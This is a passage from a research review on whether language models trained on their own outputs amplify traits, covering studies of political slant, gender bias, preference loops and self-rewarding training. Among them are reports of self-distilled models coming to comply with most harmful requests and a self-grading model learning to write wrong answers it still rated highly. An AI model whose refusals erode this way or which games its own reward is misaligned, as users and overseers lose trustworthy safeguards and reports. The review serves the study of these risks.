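Each trip from the adviser to the users and back multiplies the confidence already in the loop by this product. At 1.1, old confidence grows by 10% per trip and eventually outpaces any correction from new measurements, so early errors become permanent. At 0.9, old confidence fades and the group finds the right answer. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in, although Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows.

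Nothing in this model favours one wrong answer over another. The early errors are random, so if many separate populations went through the same process, their false beliefs would average out to the truth. The model therefore explains lost variety and misplaced certainty better than it explains a trait that grows in one direction.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with language models. They gave a hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano opinions from a Reddit debating forum and had them repeatedly consult an authority, another copy of the model that summarised the group's views. The group ended up near one extreme on all four topics. The researchers did not retrain any model, and because the same model filled every role, its own biases may have determined the outcome.

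Their evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models on one website. The researchers measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what the users wrote. By their main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. Over the whole year, however, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and are not sure why the drops occurred. Even if the models caused them, changes in what people wrote do not show whether any trait grew in models later trained on such text.

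*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who pick their favourite outputs, as in the work of Ferbach and colleagues, but whose preferences move slightly towards the average of the model's current outputs after each round. With an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, users who initially liked planes raised the share of planes from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When the users initially liked cats, the same generator came to produce mostly cats. Preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's outputs in each round, so the users' original taste probably caused most of the shift.

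More troublingly, the equations imply that a model's outputs can drift even when users start with no preference. Suppose a model produces two quite different kinds of output, one 60% of the time and the other 40%. Exposure gives users a slight liking for the more common kind, so they begin to pick it more often, and the next model produces more of it. With the settings from the image experiment, the common kind would reach about 72% after 10 rounds and 97% after 20. Those settings assume that users choose from a very large number of outputs and with strong preferences, so real growth would probably be much slower.

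Such a loop is not closed, but the direction of the drift comes from the model's own habit, which users pick up and feed back to it. In practice, this would look much like a model amplifying its own traits, and a developer could not prevent it by removing every reward that favours those traits.

### Whether a trait could outlive its reward

One reply to the outside-signal view is that a reward may be needed only to start the drift. Once rewarded outputs are in the training data, later models can learn the trait from them even if nobody still rewards it. The goblins in GPT-5.5's SFT data make this plausible.

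But persistence would not show that the loop amplifies anything. In the selection example, suppose that users stop favouring the trait after round 23, when its share is 51%. The win rate falls to 50%, and the expected share stays at 51% as long as each model copies the last one exactly. If each round instead restarts from the original model and training moves it 80% of the way to the data, about half of the increase disappears in three rounds. Both outcomes are compatible with the view that selection causes the drift, but a trait that kept growing, on average over many runs, after all selection had ended would not be.

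To test whether reusing outputs as training data amplifies a habit, a developer could take a model that had acquired one from a reward, remove the reward, and continue training in two ways. In one series, each model would train on the previous model's outputs, unfiltered and sampled at a temperature of 1. The other series would train on the same amount of text from before the habit appeared. If the habit kept growing only in the first series, reuse would be causing the growth. If it held steady in the first and faded in the second, reuse would be preserving the habit without amplifying it.

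OpenAI's repairs do not provide this test, because the company both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. If goblins become rare in its later models, either change could be the reason. Goblins could also remain common because of text that people wrote. According to The Indian Express, the affair prompted a wave of jokes about ChatGPT and goblins, and future models may learn the association from them.

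## Whether the bias experiments isolate self-training as the cause

Planted traits mostly fade, but some researchers report that a model's existing biases grow stronger when it trains on its own outputs. Wang and colleagues found this for GPT-2's political slant, and Proskurina and colleagues found it for gender bias in biographies. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) describe models that refused fewer and fewer harmful requests.

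A bias can grow over the rounds without self-training being the cause. It might grow because the model trained for longer, so the experiment needs a control model that trains equally long on human text. It might also grow because outside text enters in every round, or because of how the researchers sampled the outputs. A single run can drift by chance, so the experiment needs repeated runs. To show that the bias grew in an otherwise healthy model, the experiment also has to test the model's health on data from outside the loop. The table applies these five tests to the three experiments.

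| | Political slant | Gender bias | Refusing harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control trained as long on human text | No | Yes, for some measures | No |
| What enters in every round | Openings of human articles | Openings or examples of human biographies | Requests, plus a short remark or feedback |
| Sampling | Always the most likely token; two other methods in an early version | Temperature 0.9 | Trains on token probabilities directly |
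| Repeated runs | One per setting | None reported | Three per setting |
| Health check outside the loop | No, only on the model's own articles | Yes, a general knowledge test | Yes, maths and instruction tests |

### Political slant in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles published between 2012 and 2018, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and continued training it on the results. They ran ten rounds of this. A separate classifier labelled each generated article as left, centre or right.

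Before any fine-tuning, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles leaned right and 47.9% were centrist. Training on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%. Self-training raised it to 67.6% by the sixth round, and it then levelled off. The centrist share stayed at roughly a third, so by the sixth round the left-leaning articles had almost disappeared.

With 1,518 articles, chance typically moves the measured share by little more than one percentage point, so the rise is not a measurement error. The human text in the prompts was balanced and did not obviously push the model to the right. But the first round of training, which used only human articles, had already produced a rise half as large as the one from all the self-training that followed. Without a control model trained on human articles for ten more rounds, we cannot tell how much of the later rise had the same cause.

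The sampling method is a bigger problem. The model always chose its most likely next token, equivalent to a temperature of zero. This strongly favours whatever is already common, so the loss of the rarest category is to be expected. In the first version of the paper, from 2024, Wang and colleagues also tried beam search and nucleus sampling, and the slant moved right with all three methods. Nucleus sampling is much closer to drawing tokens according to the model's probabilities, so always choosing the most likely token probably does not explain the whole drift. However, they did not run the loop with unrestricted sampling at a temperature of 1.

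The classifier's labels also become harder to interpret as the text deteriorates. One original article was an NBC News piece critical of Donald Trump's immigration policy. By the fourth round, the model's version repeatedly called the president "a man of action" and attributed Trump's travel ban to Barack Obama. The classifier gave this text a 99.5% probability of leaning right. By the tenth round, the text was mostly the words "the president" repeated, and the probability had dropped to 58%. The classifier had done well on human articles, but the researchers don't report testing its accuracy on text like this. A phrase the model keeps repeating can register as a political slant, just as strings of emojis registered as luckiness in the work of Roe and colleagues.

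### The argument that training reinforces a bias

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the drift. They assume that one direction in a model's weights, *u*, corresponds to the bias. If ∇*L* is the gradient, the direction in which the training loss rises fastest, then training moves the weights the opposite way, and the bias grows whenever

*c* = *u* · ∇*L*

is negative. This is correct, but it is little more than a definition, because it means that a bias grows if training pushes the weights towards more bias. It gives no reason to expect such a push in a closed loop, where *c* is zero on average when a model starts to train on fair samples of its own outputs.

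The researchers illustrate the idea with a simulation that has almost no sampling error. The real data lie on a scale from 0 to 1 with an average of 0.5, while an earlier, biased model has an average of 0.6. In each round, they fit a curve to 100,000 points, giving more weight to points where the previous model's curve is higher. Over ten rounds, the fitted curve moves towards 0.6 and becomes very narrow. Without the weights, the curve doesn't drift.

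The weights therefore cause the drift. If the current curve is *f*(*x*), the number of points near *x* and the weight of each point are both proportional to *f*(*x*), so the next curve is proportional to *f*(*x*)². This is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The first fit, to real data, puts the peak of the curve at 0.6 and the average at 0.571. Self-training narrows the curve around that peak without moving it, which brings the average to 0.583 after one round and almost exactly 0.6 after ten. The simulation confirms that repeated sharpening can amplify a bias, but the weights build in the sharpening from the start, so the result is not evidence that ordinary training on a model's own text works this way.

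Sharpening may also explain an earlier result on classifiers. Wang and colleagues report that *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024), by Sierra Wyllie, Ilia Shumailov and Nicolas Papernot, showed that classifiers trained on synthetic data increasingly favour one label over successive rounds. Always choosing the most likely label can have this effect, as in Taori and Hashimoto's example of nurses and doctors, although their dog classifier barely drifted.

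Wang and colleagues also argue that slant and text quality depend on different neurons, so bias amplification and collapse must be separate processes. They compared 66 GPT-2 models, taken from eleven points in each of six runs. For each of 9,216 neurons, they tested whether changes in its weight correlated with changes in slant or text quality. In the later version of the paper, they found 3,243 neurons linked to slant, 1,033 linked to quality and 389 linked to both.

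If the sets of neurons linked to slant and to quality were unrelated, about 364 neurons would be in both by chance, so the overlap shows no sign of a shared mechanism. But the tests are so lenient that about 460 neurons would pass each one by chance. The 2024 version used a much stricter threshold and found 553 neurons linked to slant and only one linked to quality, which leaves almost nothing to compare. Even a clean separation would only show which weights changed along with the slant, not that self-training changed them.

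### Why two versions of the paper disagree

Wang and colleagues tested two countermeasures that keep human text in the training data. Preservation keeps a random 10% of the human articles in each round's training data, and Accumulation trains on all the earlier datasets together with the newest one. According to the abstract of the 2024 version, both effectively mitigate bias amplification and collapse. But according to the abstract of the version published in December 2025, bias amplification persists even when collapse is mitigated.

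In the later version, both countermeasures still kept the slant down. After ten rounds, 41.9% of articles leaned right with Preservation and 42.7% with Accumulation, both lower than for the original GPT-2. These runs are also a partial control. The models trained for just as many rounds without becoming more right-leaning, so longer training alone is a less likely explanation for the drift in the main experiment.

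The difference comes from an experiment the researchers added, in which they fine-tuned GPT-2 only on 1,518 centrist articles and then ran the loop with Preservation. Text quality held up, but the share of centrist articles rose from 72.9% to 88.2% in ten rounds. The 2024 version had warned that the countermeasures might fail if the human data were one-sided, which this experiment tested.

This loop provides little evidence about the effect of self-training, though. All its human articles were centrist, including the ones the researchers kept in each round and the ones that supplied the prompts, so a model that only got better at imitating them would also write more centrist articles. The model moved closer to the human data here, unlike in the balanced experiment, where it moved away. The published claim that bias persists without collapse therefore depends on a loop in which human text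 pushed the model in the same direction as the drift. A control trained repeatedly on the same centrist articles would show whether self-training added to the drift.

### Gender bias in biographies

Proskurina and colleagues did include a control that trained only on human text. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, and 27,752 biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. To measure bias, they had the model choose between a person's real profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician, and compared its accuracy for men and women. If *d*ᵢ is the difference in percentage points for profession *i*, the overall gap is

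√((*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*₂₈²) / 28).

The original model had a gap of 10.32. The first training on human biographies raised it to 13.18, which is where the loops began.

| Gender gap | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training, human openings | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.37 | 15.90 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| Continued training, example biographies | 13.18 | 16.36 | 18.82 | 15.64 | 13.93 | 13.45 |
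| Restarted training, human openings | 13.18 | 17.51 | 17.40 | 14.15 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| Restarted training, example biographies | 13.18 | 16.39 | 16.44 | 18.15 | 19.66 | 18.90 |
| Control, human text only | 13.18 | 12.57 | 11.31 | 12.44 | 12.57 | – |

This is better evidence than the GPT-2 experiment because of its control. The gap was above its starting level in every round of all four loops, but below it in every later round of the control. Longer training therefore does not explain the increase, which probably comes from something about the model-written biographies.

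It is less clear whether the gap kept growing. Averaged over the four loops, it rose from 13.2 to 16.5 in the first round and was then 17.0, 16.0, 18.1 and 17.4. About four fifths of the increase came with the switch from human to model-written biographies, and repeating the process added little. This pattern would appear if the model wrote more stereotyped biographies than people do and the next model learned from them once. But the gap did rise further in two of the loops. In continued training with human openings, it jumped by more than four points in the fourth round. In restarted training with example biographies, it rose more gradually, from 16.4 in the second round to 19.7 in the fourth.

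Proskurina and colleagues report no repeated runs, and their results for individual professions suggest that chance has a large effect. In restarted training with human openings, where each round's model started from the same weights, the recognition rate for female nurses was higher than for male nurses by 8 points in the third round, 49 in the fourth and 12 in the fifth. Because the formula for the overall gap squares the differences, a swing like this in one profession can change the result noticeably.

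The largest changes followed stereotypes. In continued training with human openings, attorneys and nurses account for about two thirds of the increase in the sum of squares. By the fifth round, the model recognised male attorneys 49 points more often than female ones, up from 21 at the start, and female nurses 43 points more often than male ones, up from 9. The alternative answer for attorneys was "paralegal". But this pattern was far from universal. For the profession "model", the gap favoured men at the start, women in the first four rounds and men again in the fifth.

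Every loop included some human text, so none was closed. Where human openings served as prompts, the researchers kept those 30 tokens in the training text. The average biography has only 78 tokens, so more than a third of the text in each round was human. In the other loops, only the prompts contained human text. The sampling temperature of 0.9 also slightly strengthened existing associations. Even if each model copied its data exactly, five rounds at that setting would raise a 60% association to about 67%.

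### Whether the bias came before collapse

Proskurina and colleagues call this pattern "fairness collapse" and argue that it begins before ordinary model collapse. They point out that perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55 in continued training with human openings while the gap widened. However, they measured perplexity on each round's own training data. A model can easily predict text it has just trained on, especially if the text grows more repetitive. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, perplexity fell from 6.7 to 3.2 while the text broke up into repeated fragments.

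Measuring perplexity on outside text can give a different result. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) compares self-consuming models with control models trained on real text for the same number of rounds. After five rounds, perplexity on held-out human text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia-160M and 1.46 times for Gemma-2-2B.

Proskurina and colleagues also used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, whose questions do come from outside the loop. In continued training, the score fell from 42.14 to 32.08 with human openings and to 24.63 with example biographies, which is about the score expected from random guessing on four-option questions. So general ability declined too, and the order of events only partly supports the claim. With human openings, the gap rose by 2.7 points in the first round, when MMLU had barely changed. It then stayed level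 for two rounds and jumped in the fourth, by which time MMLU had fallen to 33.82.

After five trainings, the control, which was trained on human biographies, scored 34.57 on MMLU, and the model in the loop with human openings scored 33.82. Almost all of the loop model's decline therefore came from training a small model repeatedly on a narrow kind of text, and would have happened without self-training. At that point the gap was 20.37 in the loop and 12.57 in the control. This comparison is the best support for the idea that bias can grow without additional damage to general ability, although it involves only one run of each.

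With example biographies, continued training damaged the model far more. Its MMLU score had fallen to 26.85 at the same point, and the gender gap had almost returned to its starting level. The model may not have become fairer, since one that always chose "attorney" over "paralegal", whatever the biography, would have no gender gap for attorneys. In this loop the attorney gap fell from 44 points in the second round to almost zero in the fifth, while overall accuracy ended at 72%, down from 80%. Severe collapse can hide a bias, so a developer needs to check accuracy before treating a shrinking gap as an improvement.

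The researchers also report other measures of bias, but these provide little evidence about the cause. SoFA tests how much the probability a model assigns to a stereotype varies with the group it mentions. In continued training with human openings, the SoFA score doubled from 0.51 to 1.02, rising in every round and much more steadily than the occupation gap. The researchers report no SoFA scores for the control, so repeated training on biographies might have had the same effect. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model prefers the stereotyped version of a sentence. This preference rose at first but ended below its starting level.

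They also cite a widening gap between the probabilities the model assigned to men's and women's biographies. The control does have results for this measure, and they show almost the same change. The gap rose from 0.093 to 0.103 after five rounds of training on human text, compared with 0.106 in the loop with human openings.

### Refusals that weaken over the rounds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a request with some extra text, while the student receives only the request. Training adjusts the student's token probabilities to match the teacher's, and the updated model then takes both roles in the next round. The researchers used 20 harmful requests that the models initially refused or answered safely. The extra text was a short, harmless remark that did not ask the model to comply.

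Over the rounds, the models complied with more harmful requests, including ones that had not appeared in training. On a set of 440 such requests, compliance rose from 31% to as much as 97% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B. In another version, simulated users gave feedback and were told to accept refusals, but Qwen3's rate still rose to as much as 64%. The models remained as good at maths and following instructions, so this was not a general collapse. The researchers chose the training stage where the models scored worst for safety, so the figures show the effect at its peak.

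This loop was not closed, and the result depended on the extra text. Without it, teacher and student would be the same model with the same input, so their probabilities would already match and training would change nothing. The direction of the change is more puzzling, because adding the text to a prompt did not make the original model more compliant. An outside signal can apparently move a trait in a direction that its content does not suggest, which makes such signals harder to rule out by inspection.

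Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that models became more compliant after harmless training in step-by-step reasoning. A decline in safety during self-training therefore doesn't show that training on the model's own outputs caused it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not train a control on human text, but two of their comparisons narrow the possible causes. When the extra text included instructions not to help, compliance fell or stayed about the same. Randomly generated harmless prompts did not cause misalignment either. So neither the amount of training nor the use of the model's own outputs can explain the result by itself.

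### Traits the model already has

Political slant and gender bias grew, while most of the traits that Roe and colleagues planted faded or stayed level under imitation. One reason may be that restarting training from the original model pulls behaviour back toward that model's, which weakens a planted trait but would keep an existing bias near its usual level.

This explains why an existing bias might persist, but not why it would grow beyond its original level, as both biases did. The share of GPT-2's articles that leaned right rose from 46.8% before any fine-tuning to 67.6%, and the gender gap rose from 10.32 to as much as 20.37. Something must have exaggerated the original tendency, such as the sampling method or a bias in how the models learn.

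The strength of the original tendency might matter too. A model learns to associate nurses with women from a huge amount of pretraining text, and can use that association whenever a biography is ambiguous. A planted trait may come from only a few dozen examples, so if the next round's data show it only faintly, the original model has little else to learn it from. This is plausible, but none of these experiments put an existing trait and a planted one through the same loop.

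Another explanation is that collapse increases bias between groups because losing rare content favours the more common group. About 9% of the nurses in the test biographies are men. If the training data are similar, a model that gradually loses rare cases will lose male nurses first and become worse at recognising them. Left-leaning articles were likewise the rarest kind in GPT-2's output, and they almost vanished. A planted tone such as superstitious optimism has no comparable minority whose loss would strengthen it. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because attorneys were split about 62 to 38 between the sexes and their gap still grew by 28 points.

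Finally, the experiments used different models and standards. Roe and colleagues worked with models of 1 to 70 billion weights, while GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-0.5B are much smaller and may learn less accurately from their own text. Roe and colleagues also set a threshold of 15 points on their own scale. In the best-known case of bias amplification, GPT-2's right-leaning share rose by 13.9 percentage points during self-training, which would fall just short of that number, although the two scales measure different things.

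## Whether continued preference training counts as self-training alone

Roe and colleagues found one setting in which traits grew reliably while the models still wrote mostly coherent text. In this setting, each round of preference training continued from the previous round's weights. All the text in the loop came from the model or an earlier version of it, except for the requests and the examples that planted the trait. This looks like the loop that the amplification hypothesis describes, unless the preference counts as an outside signal.

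### What the DPO loss rewards

For one pair of responses, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the DPO loss as

*L* = −log σ(β × [log(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)) − log(*p*(*b*)/*q*(*b*))]).

Here *a* is the chosen response and *b* is the rejected one. For each response, *p* is its probability under the model being trained and *q* is its probability under a reference model. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

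The reference model is a frozen copy, normally of the model from the start of training. Dividing by *q* makes the loss depend only on how much training has changed each response's probability. At the start nothing has changed, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls when the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

β controls how far the model moves from the reference. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. With β at 0.4 the loss has fallen to 0.45, but with β at 0.1 only to 0.63, so there is more left to gain from moving further. A low β is a loose tether.

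Imitation training stops changing how often a model uses a phrase once that matches how often the phrase appears in the training data. The DPO loss for a single pair instead keeps falling, without reaching a minimum, as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, although the gradient gradually shrinks.

### A loop that prefers the newer model

Roe and colleagues first trained each trait into the model with 100 preference pairs, in which the chosen response showed the trait and the original model had written the rejected one. In each later round, the latest model wrote the chosen responses and the original model wrote the rejected ones. Training started from the latest model's weights and used that model as the reference. Because the reference was updated each round, it limited how far the model could move in one round but not how far it could move over several.

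A response counted as better if the newer model had written it, and no one assessed the responses themselves. This rule was meant to represent users who consistently prefer the latest version.

All the runs used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 40 to 160 pairs per round and β between 0.025 and 0.4. In the main experiment, the "lucky" trait grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per round and became extreme in some of them. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. The scores started close to the original model's, so the planted trait was barely visible when the loop began.

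The judge's coherence scores mostly stayed high, but in the bliss run checked for sentence length, the average sentence had become very short by the fourth round. One response consoled the user with a long string of fragments, many of only three or four words.

The researchers also measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in a response. It rose at first as the "lucky" trait grew, so the models were not simply converging on a stock phrase. It later fell sharply in three runs, all with a low β and at least 120 pairs per round, and those models also became incoherent. In the other runs, the trait grew without this sign of collapse.

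Restarting every round from the original model removed nearly all the growth in the trait. The only exception used a large dataset and a constant learning rate, which keeps the updates from shrinking during a round. Even then, the trait stopped growing after the second round. Much higher learning rates mostly produced incoherent models.

### Why continued rounds add up

Suppose one round of preference training adds 0.5 to a trait's log-odds. These increases accumulate if each round continues from the previous round's model, but the total increase stays at 0.5 if each round restarts from the same original model.

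| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued | 10% | 15% | 23% | 33% | 45% | 58% |
| Restarted | 10% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

In Roe and colleagues' loop, the steps would not all be equal. If each response either has the trait or lacks it, one can calculate the push at the start of a continued round. The latest model's own responses, fairly sampled, contribute nothing on average, just as imitating them would not move the trait. The whole push comes from the rejected responses, and it is proportional to

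*p* − *p*₀,

where *p* is the trait's share in the latest model's responses and *p*₀ its share in the original model's. With an original share of 10%, the push is 15 times as strong when the latest share is 40% as when it is 12%. Growth would start slowly and then speed up, so a developer who compared only the first two versions might notice nothing.

By the same calculation, if both models flatter the user in 40% of their responses, flattery is equally common among the chosen and the rejected responses, so the push towards flattery is zero. This loop therefore amplifies only the differences between the new model and the original. Those differences could include ones that nobody planted, which may be why the sentences got shorter.

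Roe and colleagues also took the rejected responses from the model two rounds back instead of the original, and the trait still grew reliably. They explain that it should grow whenever the older model shows it less than the newer one, even if the difference is too small to affect the scores. Each round therefore continues in the direction of the last change. If each step were half the size of the one before, steps starting at 0.5 would take the trait from 10% to no more than 23%. Equal steps would produce the "continued" row of the table.

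Restarting is less of a safeguard than it appears from the table. If training continued until the loss stopped falling, a restarted round would multiply the gap in log-odds between the latest model and the original by 1/β, which is 10 when β is 0.1. Most of Roe and colleagues' rounds had only 20 to 80 small updates and probably stopped far short of that point. This may explain why the one exception needed more data and a constant learning rate, but not why its growth stopped so soon.

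### Whether such a loop is closed

This loop arguably counts as self-training alone. No reward model or person compared the responses, and the rule of preferring the newer model has nothing to do with luck or misanthropy, yet it strengthened both. A low sampling temperature also strengthens some habits without carrying any information about them, and since this report does not count it as an outside signal, the rule shouldn't count as one either.

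But temperature only changes how the latest model's outputs are sampled, whereas the rule adds a label to every pair. Swapping the labels would push the trait down instead of up without changing the training text, so the text alone cannot determine the direction. Someone has to decide that newer is better, and in the situation this experiment represents, users decide it through their choices, which are an outside signal.

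The comparison with imitation also suggests that the preference drives the change. Continued training on synthetic documents amplified no trait in the same model, and in Proskurina and colleagues' experiment, continued training increased gender bias no more than restarted training did. Keeping the weights lets changes accumulate, but something still has to push them consistently in one direction. The continued runs in which hopelessness grew are only a partial exception, because those models' outputs became repetitive.

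The argument against calling the loop closed is stronger. The experiment shows that a preference can amplify a trait nobody favoured, which is an important risk, but it does not show that training on a model's unselected outputs can do the same. It also leaves the original hypothesis largely untested, because that hypothesis concerns habits a model already has, and the rule neither strengthens nor weakens habits that the old and new models share equally.

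Users' preferences still pose a practical risk even if the loop is not closed. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how many preference rounds build on one another, and tracking traits that people rate highly but developers don't want, such as exaggerated positivity.

### Models that grade their own responses

The objection that someone else chose the direction would be weaker if the model itself decided which response was better. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried this with Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned it on human-written responses and examples of grading. The model then wrote four responses to each new request, graded them out of five, and was trained with DPO to prefer the best over the worst. The updated model repeated this process once.

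From the first fine-tuned model to the last, the average response became 2.3 times as long. The model's grading also agreed with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%. Adding only the good responses to the training data did not improve the model, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the contrast between good and rejected responses.

Here a trait grew under the model's own judgement, but people had shaped that judgement. The researchers wrote the grading instructions, which gave points for covering more of the question and being comprehensive, and so clearly favoured longer responses. The wording had a large effect. Before any practice at grading, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with these instructions but only 26.6% with another set. Language models used as judges also tend to favour long responses, according to *Reinforcement Learning for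 LLM Post-Training* (2024).

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes a method that needs no grading instructions. After an initial round of DPO, it scores a new response by how much that training raised its probability, using β × log(*p*/*q*) from the loss. Further rounds train on pairs selected by these scores. This resembles the momentum in Roe and colleagues' loop, because the last change determines the next one. However, the initial round still needs preferences from another source, and the method needed a correction for length to work well.

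### Whether models prefer their own writing

A self-judging loop would be especially worrying if models favoured their own work. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had six models repeatedly criticise and revise their own outputs, keeping a revision only if the model itself scored it higher. When GPT-4 translated from Yoruba to English, a human rater found no measurable improvement after ten steps, but GPT-4's overestimate of its translations rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points on a 25-point scale.

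Xu and colleagues tested the selection step of self-rewarding training without retraining any models, although Roe and colleagues cite their work as a case of training models on their own outputs. LLaMA2-7B overrated its translations by 8.8 points when it wrote one per sentence, and by 20.9 when it picked the best of 32.

An impartial but error-prone judge would show some of the same growth, because the highest of 32 scores is likely to include an error in the translation's favour. If all the translations were equally good and the errors had a standard deviation of five points, the top-scoring one would be overrated by about ten points on average. Training on such mistakes would add noise but would not push a trait consistently in one direction.

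Comparisons between models have a similar problem. A model that wrote the better response ought to prefer it, so counting its votes for itself can make good judgement look like bias (*Beyond the Surface*, 2025). *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines only cases in which the judge's own response was wrong or inferior. It compares how often the judge voted for that response with how often the judge voted for an equally poor one from another model. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference came from uncertainty about difficult questions, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

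Some self-preference remained, especially in larger models. On one set of general requests, Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion weights showed no extra preference for their own inferior responses. The extra preference was 4.9 percentage points at 7 billion weights, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. Xu and colleagues had found less bias in the largest LLaMA2 model, but they did not use this control.

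Even if a model does prefer its own writing, that preference would not necessarily affect its training in a self-rewarding loop. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the same model wrote all four responses to a request, so a general liking for its own style would raise all four scores equally and leave their ranking unchanged. Flattery would grow only if the model scored its more flattering responses above its blunter ones. None of these studies tested whether it does.

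### Rewards based on the model's own confidence

Some methods use no judge at all, and reward a response for being one the model was already likely to give. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward is the logarithm of the response's probability under the current model. If a penalty of weight β also keeps the next model close to the current one, Rafailov and colleagues' formula for the best trade-off makes each response's new probability proportional to

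*p*^(1 + 1/β).

This has exactly the same effect as sampling whole responses at a temperature of β/(1 + β), which is 0.5 when β is 1. At that temperature, if there are only two possible responses, one with a 60% share would reach 96% in three rounds. This is the clearest example of a preference whose direction comes from the model itself, because the same reward strengthens whichever response the model already favours.

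He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that other rewards based only on a model's own outputs also sharpen its initial preferences. One is majority voting, in which the model answers a question several times and receives a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. In their experiments, performance rose and then fell with every method, although training on small datasets prevented the fall. The timing of the fall depended mainly on the model's initial tendencies, not on the training settings.

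Majority voting helps when the most common answer is right but otherwise does harm. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) analyses how such errors build up. If 70% of a model's answers agree on a wrong solution and 20% are correct, 90% of the answers receive the wrong reward. The model then becomes more confident in its mistake, which makes the next vote more one-sided. Pooling votes from several different models weakened this effect.

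Self-grading can fail in a similar way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model that evaluated its own solutions eventually learned to write wrong ones that it still rated highly. Its accuracy fell sharply while its reward kept rising. Providing the correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented this.

People still chose to reward confidence but, as when setting a low temperature, they did not choose which answer would benefit. A reward may not even need to carry information to have an effect. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites a finding by Shao and colleagues that random rewards can improve some base models.

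Confidence-based rewards are therefore the best candidate for a loop that drives itself. The evidence mostly concerns problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and He and colleagues exclude more general self-rewarding methods like Yuan and colleagues'. Flattery may behave differently, because a model can flatter in thousands of differently worded responses, each unlikely on its own. If flattery does behave like a choice between two answers, a confidence reward would strengthen it only in a model that usually flatters. Preferring the newer model's responses to the original model's can make even a rare trait common, as long as the original model shows it less.

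## Whether human data in the mix stops the drift

Developers keep most of the human text they have collected and add newer text, some of which models wrote, so real training is seldom a closed loop. Human text in the mix might keep a model's overall error from growing. Separately, it might hold a particular trait near the level that people show. Most of the mathematics concerns overall error.

### Why keeping the old data limits the error

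*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* compares replacement and accumulation in linear regression, where a model learns *d* weights that turn a list of inputs into a predicted number. The first model learns from *n* real examples, whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². It then produces new answers for the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same size, and the next model learns from those. Under replacement, the expected squared error of the *k*th model is

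σ²*d*/(*n* − *d* − 1) × *k*,

which grows without limit. Under accumulation it is

σ²*d*/(*n* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first model's error.

The difference comes from dilution. The *k*th batch makes up only 1/*k* of the data when it is added, so its noise shifts the model 1/*k* as far as it would alone and adds 1/*k*² as much squared error. No new real data is added, and by the hundredth model the original examples are 1% of the total, but each new batch is too diluted to do much damage. If each model instead trains on an equally large set written entirely by its predecessor, the total squared error grows in proportion to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which increases slowly but without limit, so a large dataset is not enough by itself.

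The same researchers trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The table shows their loss on stories from the original collection that were held back from training. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better.

| | First model | Fourth, accumulation | Fourth, replacement | Tenth, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights, temperature 1 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
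| GPT-2, 9 million weights, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million weights | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

Accumulation prevented the decline, but the added outputs probably did not cause the small improvement. The later models had more data and so trained for longer. In a version with a fifth of the stories, accumulation lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28 by the fourth model, whereas three passes over the original stories gave the first model a loss of 1.99. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, whether or not humans wrote it.

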